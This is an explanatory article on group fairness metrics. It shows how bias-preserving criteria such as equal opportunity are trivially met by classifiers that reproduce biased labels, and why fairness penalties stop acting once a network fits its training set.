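# Fairness metrics that preserve label bias, and why zero training error satisfies them trivially

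## Labels, error rates and the main group fairness criteria

Group fairness metrics are statistical tests for unequal treatment in automated decisions. Each one compares a rate, such as the share of applicants a program accepts or the share of good applicants it turns away, between groups defined by a characteristic such as sex or race. Researchers and companies apply these metrics to programs that sort job applications, approve loans or estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most of the metrics measure a program against the answers already recorded in the data, so a program that reproduces those answers exactly will pass, however prejudiced the people who recorded them were. A modern neural network can memorize its training examples and so pass on those examples, even if its errors on new cases fall mostly on one group.

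### Classifiers and their data

Most of the programs at issue are binary classifiers. A binary classifier takes the information on file about a person (the features) and returns one of two answers, such as "hire" or "reject". A learning algorithm works out the classifier's rule from past cases, each of which pairs a person's features with a label, the recorded answer that the classifier has to predict. One answer is called positive and coded 1, and the other is called negative and coded 0. In hiring, the positive answer is the one the applicant wants. In work on criminal justice, "positive" usually means a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant.

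The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives race, gender, religion, nationality and age as examples, and adds that a feature may deserve protection in one task but not in another. EU law is less flexible. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) lists its protected grounds as race and ethnicity, gender, religion and belief, age, disability and sexual orientation.

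Deleting the attribute from the data does not stop a classifier from using it, because other features reveal it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, converted the essays, résumés, transcripts and reference letters of applicants to a master's programme into lists of numbers and left out the gender field. Given one man and one woman, a simple model could still tell which was which 99.6% of the time. This is why people examine a classifier's decisions group by group, whatever its inputs are.

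Developers normally split their labelled cases into three parts. The learning algorithm fits the classifier to the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and the test set only for the final measurement. The validation and test sets are called held-out data because the algorithm does not fit the classifier to them.

A classifier has zero training error, also called interpolation, when it predicts every label in the training set correctly. This almost never happens with a few columns of census-style data, because two people with identical entries may have different labels. Near-zero training error is common with deep networks and images, as Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. Training error measures how well the network fits examples it has already processed, and measuring its error rates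 on new people requires held-out data.

### Counting the errors

Every rate in the fairness literature comes from a table of four counts, which the evaluator draws up separately for each group.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Label positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Label negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The true positive rate is the share of positively labelled people whom the classifier predicts positive, TP / (TP + FN). The false negative rate is the share of positively labelled people whom it predicts negative, FN / (TP + FN), so the two rates add up to one. The false positive rate is the share of negatively labelled people whom it predicts positive, FP / (FP + TN). The selection rate is the share of all people in the group, regardless of label, whom it predicts positive, (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

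Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for developers, gives the example of a college admissions model that assesses 80 candidates from a majority group, 35 of them qualified, and 20 from a minority group, 15 of them qualified. It accepts 14 from the majority and 6 from the minority, all of them qualified. The true positive rate is 40% in both groups (14/35 and 6/15), but the selection rate is 17.5% (14/80) in the majority and 30% (6/20) in the minority. The criteria below differ on which of these rates should match, so they disagree about whether the model treats the two groups equally.

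### Five criteria

Y is the label, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction and G is the person's group, either A or B. Group A's true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A), the probability of a positive prediction among people in group A whose label is positive.

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the equal opportunity criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They wanted people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The equal opportunity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates. Zietlow and colleagues and several other research teams abbreviate it as DEO. The gap in false negative rates is the same size, because each group's false negative rate is one minus its true positive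 rate.

Equalized odds, from the same 2016 paper, adds a demand about the people with negative labels:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds is meant to prevent a classifier from scoring well overall by being accurate only on the majority group. Adding the gap between groups in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates gives a single measure of how far a classifier is from satisfying the criterion.

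Predictive parity starts from the prediction and asks how often it agrees with the label:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Each side is a positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP). The criterion is meant to ensure that a positive decision is equally strong evidence in every group.

Calibration extends that idea to classifiers that first compute a score S and then compare it with a threshold. In the definition that Chouldechova (2017) gives in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, every score value s must go with the same frequency of positive labels in each group:

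P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

A judge can then interpret a risk score of 7 the same way for every defendant. A stricter definition of calibration also requires the score to equal the frequency of positive labels, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are labeled positive. A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once someone sets a threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in the two groups.

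Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is meant for settings such as employment and admissions, where a law or an institution may want each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. It is the only one of the five criteria whose formula does not use the label Y.

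A classifier can easily satisfy some of these criteria and violate others. In a second example from Google, both groups have a selection rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 33%, so demographic parity and equal opportunity hold. The false positive rates are 21.7% and 22.2%, which narrowly violates equalized odds. The positive predictive values are 37.5% and 33.3%, which violates predictive parity.

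Sometimes the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed how both findings could be correct. If p is a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members with a positive label, then the counts in the table force the relation

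FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV is the positive predictive value. In the Florida records behind the dispute, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups. The formula then fixes its false positive rate at about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants, and no adjustment can bring those two figures together while the other two stay equal. The conflict disappears if the base rates are the same. It also disappears if PPV is 100%, since the right-hand side is then zero for everyone; the college model that accepted only qualified candidates was a case of this.

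### The label and what it stands for

These calculations all take Y as given. Hardt and colleagues call Y the "true outcome" and consider it an advantage of their criteria that a predictor identical to Y always satisfies them. They write that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". That description is fair in their own example, where Y is whether a borrower defaulted. In many other applications, the label is a substitute for a fact that nobody recorded. This report calls that missing fact the target.

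In hiring, the standard case, an employer wants to know who is qualified or would do well in the job, but its records show who got hired. Isley and colleagues say the better label is missing because "success" in a role is ambiguous and because employers observe it only for the people they hired. Probation results are also flawed labels, though they look more objective than a manager's choice. Wachter and colleagues note that a failed probation may reflect a hostile workplace, and that probation records exist only for people a manager had already picked. According to *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), a system that uses past salary as a measure of an employee's quality will carry existing pay disparities into its definition of quality.

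St George's Medical School once used an algorithm trained on its own earlier admissions decisions, and withdrew it because it had learned to screen out women and racial minorities (Coston 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*).

In criminal justice, the gap is between being arrested and having offended. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. For robbery the figures were 36% and 19%, and for murder 73% and 67%. Much of the difference reflected differences in arrest rates between places. In Memphis, 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black and police made an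 arrest in 26% of cases, while in the Nashville area 57% were Black and police made an arrest in 54%. Within each area, Black and White offenders faced similar arrest rates.

These records leave out unreported crimes, and some of the arrests were surely wrongful, so they do not give the true rate of offending. But they do show that an arrest label misses more of one group's violent offences than of the other's. The direction of this gap may surprise readers who expect police data to overstate offending by Black people. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities are more likely to be arrested. It is unsafe to assume which group a label disfavours without looking at the offence and place.

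Label bias means errors in labels whose rate or direction differs systematically between groups. A clerk who mistypes one form in fifty, regardless of whose form it is, adds noise rather than bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) represents label bias with two variables, an unobserved fair label and a recorded label that is a distorted copy of it, on average less favourable to the disadvantaged group.

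### A hiring example

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. Past managers labelled all 50 qualified applicants in A "hire", but only 30 of the 50 in B. They labelled no unqualified applicants "hire" in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, labelled "hire" | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified, labelled "reject" | 0 | 20 |
| Unqualified, labelled "hire" | 0 | 0 |
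| Unqualified, labelled "reject" | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The labels contain 20 errors, all in group B and all against the applicant, so this is a pure case of label bias. A developer would see 50 positive labels in A and 30 in B in the managers' file, but could not tell from it whether the managers had been unfair or B had fewer qualified applicants.

The rows can separate qualified from unqualified people only because the example is invented. Researchers who work with real files have to assume a ground truth in much the same way. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 real applications, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, and then created biased labels by raising the men's scores and lowering the women's.

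Training a classifier on the managers' file raises the questions of whether the labels are fair and whether the classifier reproduces them equally well for each group on new cases. In this example the labels are unfair, but finding that out requires knowing who was qualified. The table doesn't show how well the classifier reproduces the labels for each group, because that depends on the errors it makes with held-out applicants. A classifier could reproduce the managers' decisions equally well for both groups and still turn away 20 qualified people from B.

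## Why a classifier that reproduces its labels satisfies equal opportunity

A classifier trained on the managers' file could repeat every decision in it, including the 20 rejections of qualified people from group B. That classifier would have an equal opportunity gap of exactly zero. The proof takes two lines and also works for most other metrics developers use.

### The proof

Suppose that Ŷ = Y for every person in the data. Group A's true positive rate is then

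P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = 1

The middle expression is the share of people with positive labels who have positive labels, which is all of them. Nothing in it depends on the group, so group B's true positive rate is also 1, and the equal opportunity gap is 1 − 1 = 0. The false positive rate works the same way:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = 0

Group B's false positive rate is 0 as well, so equalized odds also holds.

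Each group must contain at least one person with each label. If nobody in group B had a positive label, its true positive rate would be 0/0 and the gap would be undefined. The proof does not depend on where the labels came from. Even if the managers had flipped a coin for every applicant in group B, a classifier that reproduced the coin flips would have a gap of zero.

A classifier that reproduces its labels almost perfectly also comes close to satisfying equal opportunity. If it gets a share e of a group's labels wrong, and a share p of the group has positive labels, its false negative rate in that group is at most e/p, which it reaches when all its errors are false negatives. In the managers' file, 50% of group A and 30% of group B have positive labels. A classifier that got 1% of the labels wrong in each group would have false negative rates of at most 2% and 3.3%, so its equal opportunity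 gap could not exceed 3.3 percentage points. The bound is much weaker when positive labels are rare. If only 2% of a group had positive labels, a classifier with 99% accuracy in that group could still miss half of them.

The proof applies to any set of people the evaluator uses to measure the equal opportunity gap. A deep network with zero training error therefore has a gap of zero on its training set, whatever its error rates on new applicants.

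### Which other criteria the proof covers

Predictive parity compares positive predictive values, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G). Since Ŷ = Y, this equals P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G), which is 1 in every group. Overall accuracy, the share of a group's predictions that match the labels, is 100% in every group by assumption. For calibration, the prediction can be treated as a score of 0 or 1. In every group, everyone with a score of 1 has a positive label and nobody with a score of 0 does. The classifier also meets the stricter definition of calibration, because the frequencies of positive labels (100% and 0%) equal the scores.

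Demographic parity is different, because its formula does not condition on the label. The same substitution gives

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = A)

so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. A classifier that copies the labels satisfies demographic parity only if the groups happen to have the same share of positive labels. In the managers' file the shares are 50% and 30%, so the classifier misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

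A short calculation shows how much of a difference in labels equalized odds lets through. Under equalized odds both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), so a group with base rate p has a selection rate of TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p for group A − p for group B)

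For a classifier that copies the labels, TPR − FPR is 1, so decision rates differ between groups by as much as label rates do. A less accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a smaller difference in decision rates. To remove the difference entirely, its TPR must equal its FPR, which makes its decisions unrelated to the label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*: a classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if the base rates are equal or it decides at random. In their invented mortgage example, 200 of 2,000 younger applicants and 2,000 of 6,000 more established ones repay on time. A classifier that approves 30% of the people who repay and 30% of those who don't, in each group, satisfies both criteria but is no better than choosing at random. A perfectly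 accurate classifier would approve 10% of the younger group and 33% of the other.

### Two classifiers for the hiring example

In the hiring example, each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the managers rejected 20 of the qualified applicants in group B. We can compare two classifiers on these applicants. The label copier repeats the managers' decisions. The qualification classifier, which could exist only in an invented example, hires exactly the qualified applicants.

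| | Label copier: A | Label copier: B | Qualification classifier: A | Qualification classifier: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate, against the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, against the labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% (20/70) |
| Positive predictive value, against the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% (30/50) |
| Accuracy, against the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
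| Qualified applicants hired | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A developer can compute every row except the last. Both classifiers have an equal opportunity gap of zero, so the metric cannot distinguish them. The true positive rate counts only the 80 people with positive labels, and both classifiers hire all of them. The 20 people whom the managers wronged have negative labels, so the rate excludes them.

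The label copier scores better on the other label-based metrics. Measured against the labels, the qualification classifier makes 20 false positives in group B, although all 20 people are qualified. These give it gaps between the groups of 29 percentage points in false positive rate, 40 in positive predictive value and 20 in accuracy, while the label copier has no gaps. The qualification classifier's overall accuracy is 90%, compared with the copier's 100%. A developer who chose between the two on accuracy, equalized odds or predictive parity would pick the label copier, which rejects 20 qualified people. The qualification classifier does better on demographic parity here, but only because the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants.

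The two classifiers tie on equal opportunity because the managers' only error was to reject qualified applicants. Suppose the managers had also labelled ten unqualified applicants in group A "hire". The qualification classifier would then accept 50 of the 60 people with positive labels in group A (83%) and all 30 in group B, a gap of 17 points. The label copier would still have a gap of zero.

A different formula using the same data would not solve the problem. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the prediction and the protected attribute, which in the binary case means the four counts for each group. They constructed two scenarios in which fairness has different intuitive meanings but the joint distributions are identical, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. The same reasoning applies to label bias. If a second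 company really had only 30 qualified applicants in group B and its managers identified all of them, its data would be identical to the first company's. A label copier would produce the same counts at both companies, even though it would reject 20 qualified people at the first and make no mistakes at the second. Both copiers would fail demographic parity and satisfy equal opportunity.

### A case where equal opportunity corrects biased labels

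Equal opportunity can help correct for label bias even though it cannot detect it. In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl studied training data in which some positive examples from group B are missing or have negative labels. They proved that if the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased data while satisfying equal opportunity is also the most accurate one possible on the correct data.

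In a harsher version of the hiring example, suppose the managers had labelled only 20 of group B's 50 qualified applicants "hire", picking them at random, and that an application reveals whether someone is qualified but not whether the managers picked them. Rejecting everyone in group B would then make the fewest errors against the labels, 20, compared with 30 for hiring all the qualified people. But it would give group B a true positive rate of 0 against group A's 100%, which equal opportunity forbids. Of the remaining rules, the one with the fewest errors hires the qualified people in both groups. Equalized odds would forbid that rule, because the 30 qualified people in group B whom the managers didn't pick would count as false positives. Blum and Stangl found that equalized odds and demographic parity do not recover the best classifier under such broad conditions.

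*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, as long as the most accurate classifier on the correct data is fair and robust.

Equal opportunity corrects the bias in the hiring example only because the classifier cannot predict which qualified people the managers rejected. If it could, it could copy the labels exactly, with a gap of zero and no errors against the labels, and the requirement would give no reason to prefer another classifier. Random mistakes are unpredictable for new applicants, but a network that memorizes its training set reproduces the mistakes in that set. Prejudice is often not random. If the managers had rejected everyone from group B who attended a certain college, a classifier could learn that rule and apply it to new applicants.

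### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort fairness metrics into two classes. A metric is bias-preserving if a classifier that predicts every label correctly always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if such a classifier can fail it. They devised the classification to compare metrics with the aims of EU non-discrimination law, but a metric can be classified by algebra alone, by substituting the label for the prediction in its formula and checking whether the formula becomes trivially true.

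They applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey by Verma and Rubin. Eleven passed outright.

| Metric | What must match between groups | Value when every prediction equals its label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | 100% |
| False positive error rate balance | false positive rate | 0% |
| Equalized odds | both of these rates | 100% and 0% |
| Predictive parity | share of positive predictions that are correct | 100% |
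| Conditional use accuracy equality | share of positive predictions that are correct, and the same for negative ones | 100% and 100% |
| Overall accuracy equality | share of all predictions that are correct | 100% |
| Treatment equality | ratio of false negatives to false positives | 0/0 |
| Calibration (test-fairness) | frequency of positive labels at each score | 100% at score 1, 0% at score 0 |
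| Well-calibration | the same frequency, which must also equal the score | 100% at score 1, 0% at score 0 |
| Balance for the positive class | average score of people with positive labels | 1 |
| Balance for the negative class | average score of people with negative labels | 0 |

Treatment equality compares groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives, which are undefined for a classifier without errors. It passes the test only if the condition is written without division, for example by multiplying each group's false negatives by the other group's false positives and comparing the products. In the paper's appendix, several formulas, including those for predictive parity and equal opportunity, have the prediction and the label swapped. This does not affect how the metrics are classified, because the prediction and the label are identical under the test.

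Wachter and colleagues count 13 of the 20 metrics as bias-preserving. Two of these are fairness through unawareness, which forbids a classifier from using the protected attribute, and causal discrimination, which requires the same prediction for two people who differ only in that attribute. A perfect classifier satisfies these two only if it can predict every label without using the protected attribute. Suppose the managers hired a man and rejected a woman whose applications were otherwise identical. Only a classifier that used sex could reproduce both labels, and it would violate both metrics. Such pairs are rare when applications are detailed.

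The remaining seven are bias-transforming. They include demographic parity and a conditional version that compares selection rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. A third, fairness through awareness, requires similar people to have similar chances of a positive decision. The last four rely on a causal model of how the protected attribute affects a person's other characteristics.

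A classifier can pass an equal opportunity test without preserving any bias. The qualification classifier passes, and it corrects all of the managers' wrong decisions. A bias-transforming metric such as demographic parity can also fail to detect a classifier that copies biased labels. If the managers had offset their 20 wrongful rejections in group B by hiring 20 unqualified people from the same group, both groups would have 50% positive labels. The label copier would then satisfy demographic parity while still rejecting 20 qualified applicants.

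Wachter and colleagues use "bias" more broadly than it is used in "label bias". They define social bias as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group, and they treat the term as neutral until someone has judged the preference's effects. A bias-preserving metric therefore preserves both justified and unjustified differences between groups. Wachter and colleagues recommend deciding whether the differences in the labels are acceptable before using such a metric. After that, the choice between equal opportunity, predictive parity and other bias-preserving metrics only determines how a classifier distributes its mistakes.

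A classifier that hires everybody also satisfies these metrics trivially. Its true positive rate and false positive rate are 100% in both groups, so it satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. Unlike the label copier, it has poor accuracy, so a developer would never keep it. Developers look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies their chosen metric, and Wachter and colleagues give this as their reason for testing metrics with a perfectly accurate one. When accuracy is measured against biased labels, the label copier is the best possible result of that search.

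The need for labels also limits where people can use bias-preserving metrics. An employer can check demographic parity as soon as it has made its decisions, but to check equal opportunity it also needs labels for the applicants it rejected. Wachter and colleagues point out that the only way to get these labels would often be to give positive decisions to people at random, which a bank, for example, is unlikely to do with loans.

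### Why the impossibility theorems exempt perfect prediction

The label copier satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration together, although the groups have different base rates. The impossibility theorems that came out of the COMPAS dispute do not rule this out, because they do not cover perfect prediction.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imposed three requirements on scores between 0 and 1. Calibration within groups, the stricter kind of calibration, means each score equals the frequency of positive labels among the people in each group who receive it. Balance for the positive class means people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people with negative labels. They proved that a score can meet all three requirements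 only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

One equation is enough to see why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. That average combines the average score of the group's positives, m₁, with the average score of its negatives, m₀:

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

Rearranging gives m₀ = p / (1 − p) × (1 − m₁). Under the balance requirements, both groups have the same m₀ and m₁. With the managers' base rates, m₀ must equal 1 − m₁ for group A (where p is 50%) and 3/7 × (1 − m₁) for group B (where p is 30%). Both can be true only if m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1. Every positive then has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

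Chouldechova's formula also exempts perfect prediction, because its right-hand side is zero when the PPV is 1. The paper's first version, from October 2016, states the formula only for a PPV strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes perfect prediction. The February 2017 revision drops that restriction and does not mention the exception.

This exemption is wider than the one in the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. It also covers the college model from Google's lesson, which is far from perfect because it rejects most of the qualified candidates. That model is not calibrated among the people it rejects, since 32% of the rejected majority candidates are qualified (21 of 66), compared with 64% of the rejected minority candidates (9 of 14).

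Researchers usually treat perfect prediction as a curiosity. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), Berk and colleagues give an example with 500 men and 50 women, in which 80% of each group fail and a classifier predicts every case correctly. They then change the data so that only 67% of the women fail. Every prediction is still correct, and only demographic parity is no longer satisfied. They call this setting "fanciful". *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) describes perfect accuracy and equal base rates as two "exceedingly rare" scenarios.

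They are right about predicting how new people will behave, but a deep network can match every label in its training set, and the theorems do not require those labels to be true. Kleinberg and colleagues describe positives as people who "truly possess" the property in question, yet the property in their criminal justice example is a future arrest. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would be exempt from the theorem even if police arrested one group more readily than another for the same conduct. In the hiring example, the label copier is exempt. The qualification classifier, judged against the same labels, has unequal false positive rates and unequal positive predictive values, so it seems to face a trade-off that the label copier does not.

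### The case for accepting the perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues designed their tests so that a perfect predictor would pass, because it fails demographic parity whenever the groups have different base rates. If a larger share of one group will default on a loan, a bank that knew exactly who would default could satisfy demographic parity only by refusing some people who would repay or lending to some who would not. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives the example of predicting physical strength, where requiring equal results for men and women could make a model too inaccurate to use.

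Because equal opportunity permits perfect prediction, improving a classifier's accuracy also helps satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, labeled by whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They calculated that a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity across four racial groups, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. A better score would reduce the profit lost to equal opportunity, and a perfect one would eliminate that loss. Demographic parity would still reduce profit as long as the groups' default rates differed.

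Their other argument concerns incentives. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, so creditworthy people in that group miss out on loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group. If it can't tell good borrowers from bad ones in a group, it has to approve more bad ones to reach that share. It loses money on those loans, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

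These arguments are good when the label accurately records the fact that matters. Yeom and Tschantz prove a version of this. By their definition, a classifier amplifies disparity if the difference in selection rates between groups is larger than the difference in the underlying quality, such as real creditworthiness. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds cannot amplify disparity if the labels match that quality exactly, because TPR − FPR is never more than 1. This guarantee does not hold when the labels are inaccurate. The label copier, for example, satisfies equalized odds but selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other, although the groups are equally qualified.

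The guarantee does not extend to every bias-preserving metric. Yeom and Tschantz show that predictive parity allows almost any difference in selection rates, even when the labels are correct. Equal opportunity alone is also too weak, because an employer could hire everyone in group A and only the qualified people in group B, and the true positive rate would be 100% in both.

Biased labels also reverse the incentive argument. If an employer collects better data for predicting its managers' decisions, its classifier will reproduce their prejudice more faithfully, and the classifier's equal opportunity gap will shrink.

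In their conclusion, Hardt and colleagues advise readers to choose reliable target variables, and they warn that the measurement of the target may be biased and that satisfying the criterion is not conclusive proof of fairness. Chouldechova also acknowledges that her analysis assumes the recorded outcome is a suitable measure. But when Hardt and colleagues introduce equal opportunity, their examples of a positive outcome are "not defaulting on a loan", "admission to a college" and "receiving a promotion". Whether a borrower defaults depends largely on the borrower, while admissions and promotions are other people's decisions. A perfect predictor of promotions would select exactly the people whom past managers chose.

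## Why fairness penalties stop acting once a network fits its training set

Many developers build a fairness metric into training as a penalty that grows with the difference between groups. The learning algorithm computes this penalty on the training set. If a network matches every label there, its equal opportunity gap is zero, so the penalty is also zero and no longer affects what the network learns.

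### How a network comes to fit every label

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn a person's features into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels. Training goes through the examples in small batches and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. If one part of the loss has a gradient of zero, that part has no effect on the weights.

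Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can memorize in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but its accuracy on the test photographs was 9.8%, about what guessing would achieve. With the correct labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 86% on the test set. Training accuracy was the same whether the network had learned to recognize objects or had memorized random labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

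Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorize any set of labels for n examples with d features each, as long as no two examples are identical. The first d weights combine each person's features into a single unique number, which puts the people in order. The next n weights are thresholds, one for each hidden unit. Each unit corresponds to one person, and its threshold keeps it at zero for everyone earlier in the order. The last n weights can then correct each person's score in turn without changing the earlier ones. For the managers' file of 200 applicants, with perhaps 30 features each, 430 weights would be enough.

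A network can therefore reach zero training error only if it has enough weights and no two people in the training set have identical features but different labels. It also needs enough training time, as the Inception network started fitting the random labels only after several passes through the training set. Regularization, which restrains a network from fitting its training set too closely, only sometimes prevents memorization. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, stopped one of the networks from fitting random labels, but not others.

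Developers who care only about average accuracy have little reason to stop short of zero training error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which test error kept falling as networks grew, even after training error had reached zero.

### One training run with a penalty

Suppose a developer trains a large network on the managers' file and wants it to satisfy equal opportunity. The usual approach is to minimize a combined loss:

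total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The prediction loss is normally cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for a person with a positive label and −ln(1 − score) for a person with a negative one, averaged over everyone. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. A simple penalty for equal opportunity is (m_A − m_B)², where m_A and m_B are the average scores of the people labelled "hire" in each group. The penalty uses scores instead of true positive rates because a true positive rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient.

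The table shows an invented training run with λ = 1. The last column compares how strongly the penalty and the prediction loss push up the score of a typical person in group B with a "hire" label.

| Stage of training | m_A | m_B | Penalty | Push from the penalty, relative to the push from the prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 160% |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 60% |
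| Late | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 1.3% |

Early in the run, the penalty affects the weights more than the label does. By the end, it hardly matters compared with the label, and its gradient is about 24,000 times smaller. The gradient of a squared difference is proportional to the difference, which has fallen from 0.2 to 0.001. The gradient also contains the factor s(1 − s), where s is the person's score, and this factor has fallen from 0.24 to 0.002 because a score near 0 or 1 barely responds to changes in the weights.

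A larger penalty weight λ would delay the point at which the penalty stops acting, but the network would still end up fitting the labels. Scores that equal the labels minimize both the prediction loss and the penalty, so there is no trade-off between them for λ to control. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) proves that a wide enough two-layer network can come close to the best achievable loss while nearly satisfying constraints such as equal opportunity. But every network that memorizes its training set satisfies equal opportunity on that set, including networks that will treat new applicants very unequally.

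The penalty still has some effect when training error first reaches zero, because zero error only requires every score to be on the correct side of the threshold, and a score of 0.6 is enough for that. The effect fades as further training pushes the scores close to 0 and 1.

A demographic parity penalty, by contrast, can still act once the network fits its training set, because it compares the average scores of everyone in each group, whatever their labels. If the scores equal the labels in the managers' file, those averages are 0.5 and 0.3, and the squared difference is 0.04. Lowering one group A applicant's score from 1 by a small amount δ would then add δ/200 to the prediction loss and take 0.004δ off the penalty. With any λ above 1.25, this change lowers the total loss, so training can move the scores away from the labels.

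A demographic parity penalty conflicts with accuracy throughout training, so the developer has to decide how much parity and how much accuracy to give up. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares several of these penalties and finds that some limit the parity gap well at low accuracy but quickly fail to limit it as accuracy rises.

### MinDiff on small and large networks

MinDiff is the main training penalty in the fairness toolkit of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to compare the whole distribution of scores in each group, not just the averages. The penalty takes the average similarity between pairs of scores within group A, adds the same figure for group B, and subtracts twice the average similarity between scores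 from different groups. The similarity of two scores x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/l²), where l sets how close two scores must be to count as alike. If both groups have the same score distribution, the penalty is zero.

Once the differences between scores are all much smaller than l, this formula reduces to about 2(m_A − m_B)²/l². MinDiff then acts like the simple penalty in the invented run and disappears in the same way.

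Prost and colleagues tested MinDiff on census records of over 40,000 people, using a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units to predict who earned more than $50,000. Without MinDiff, the network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. MinDiff could reduce that difference to less than one point while keeping accuracy above 83%. A network this small cannot match every label in the census data, so it still made training errors that the penalty could change.

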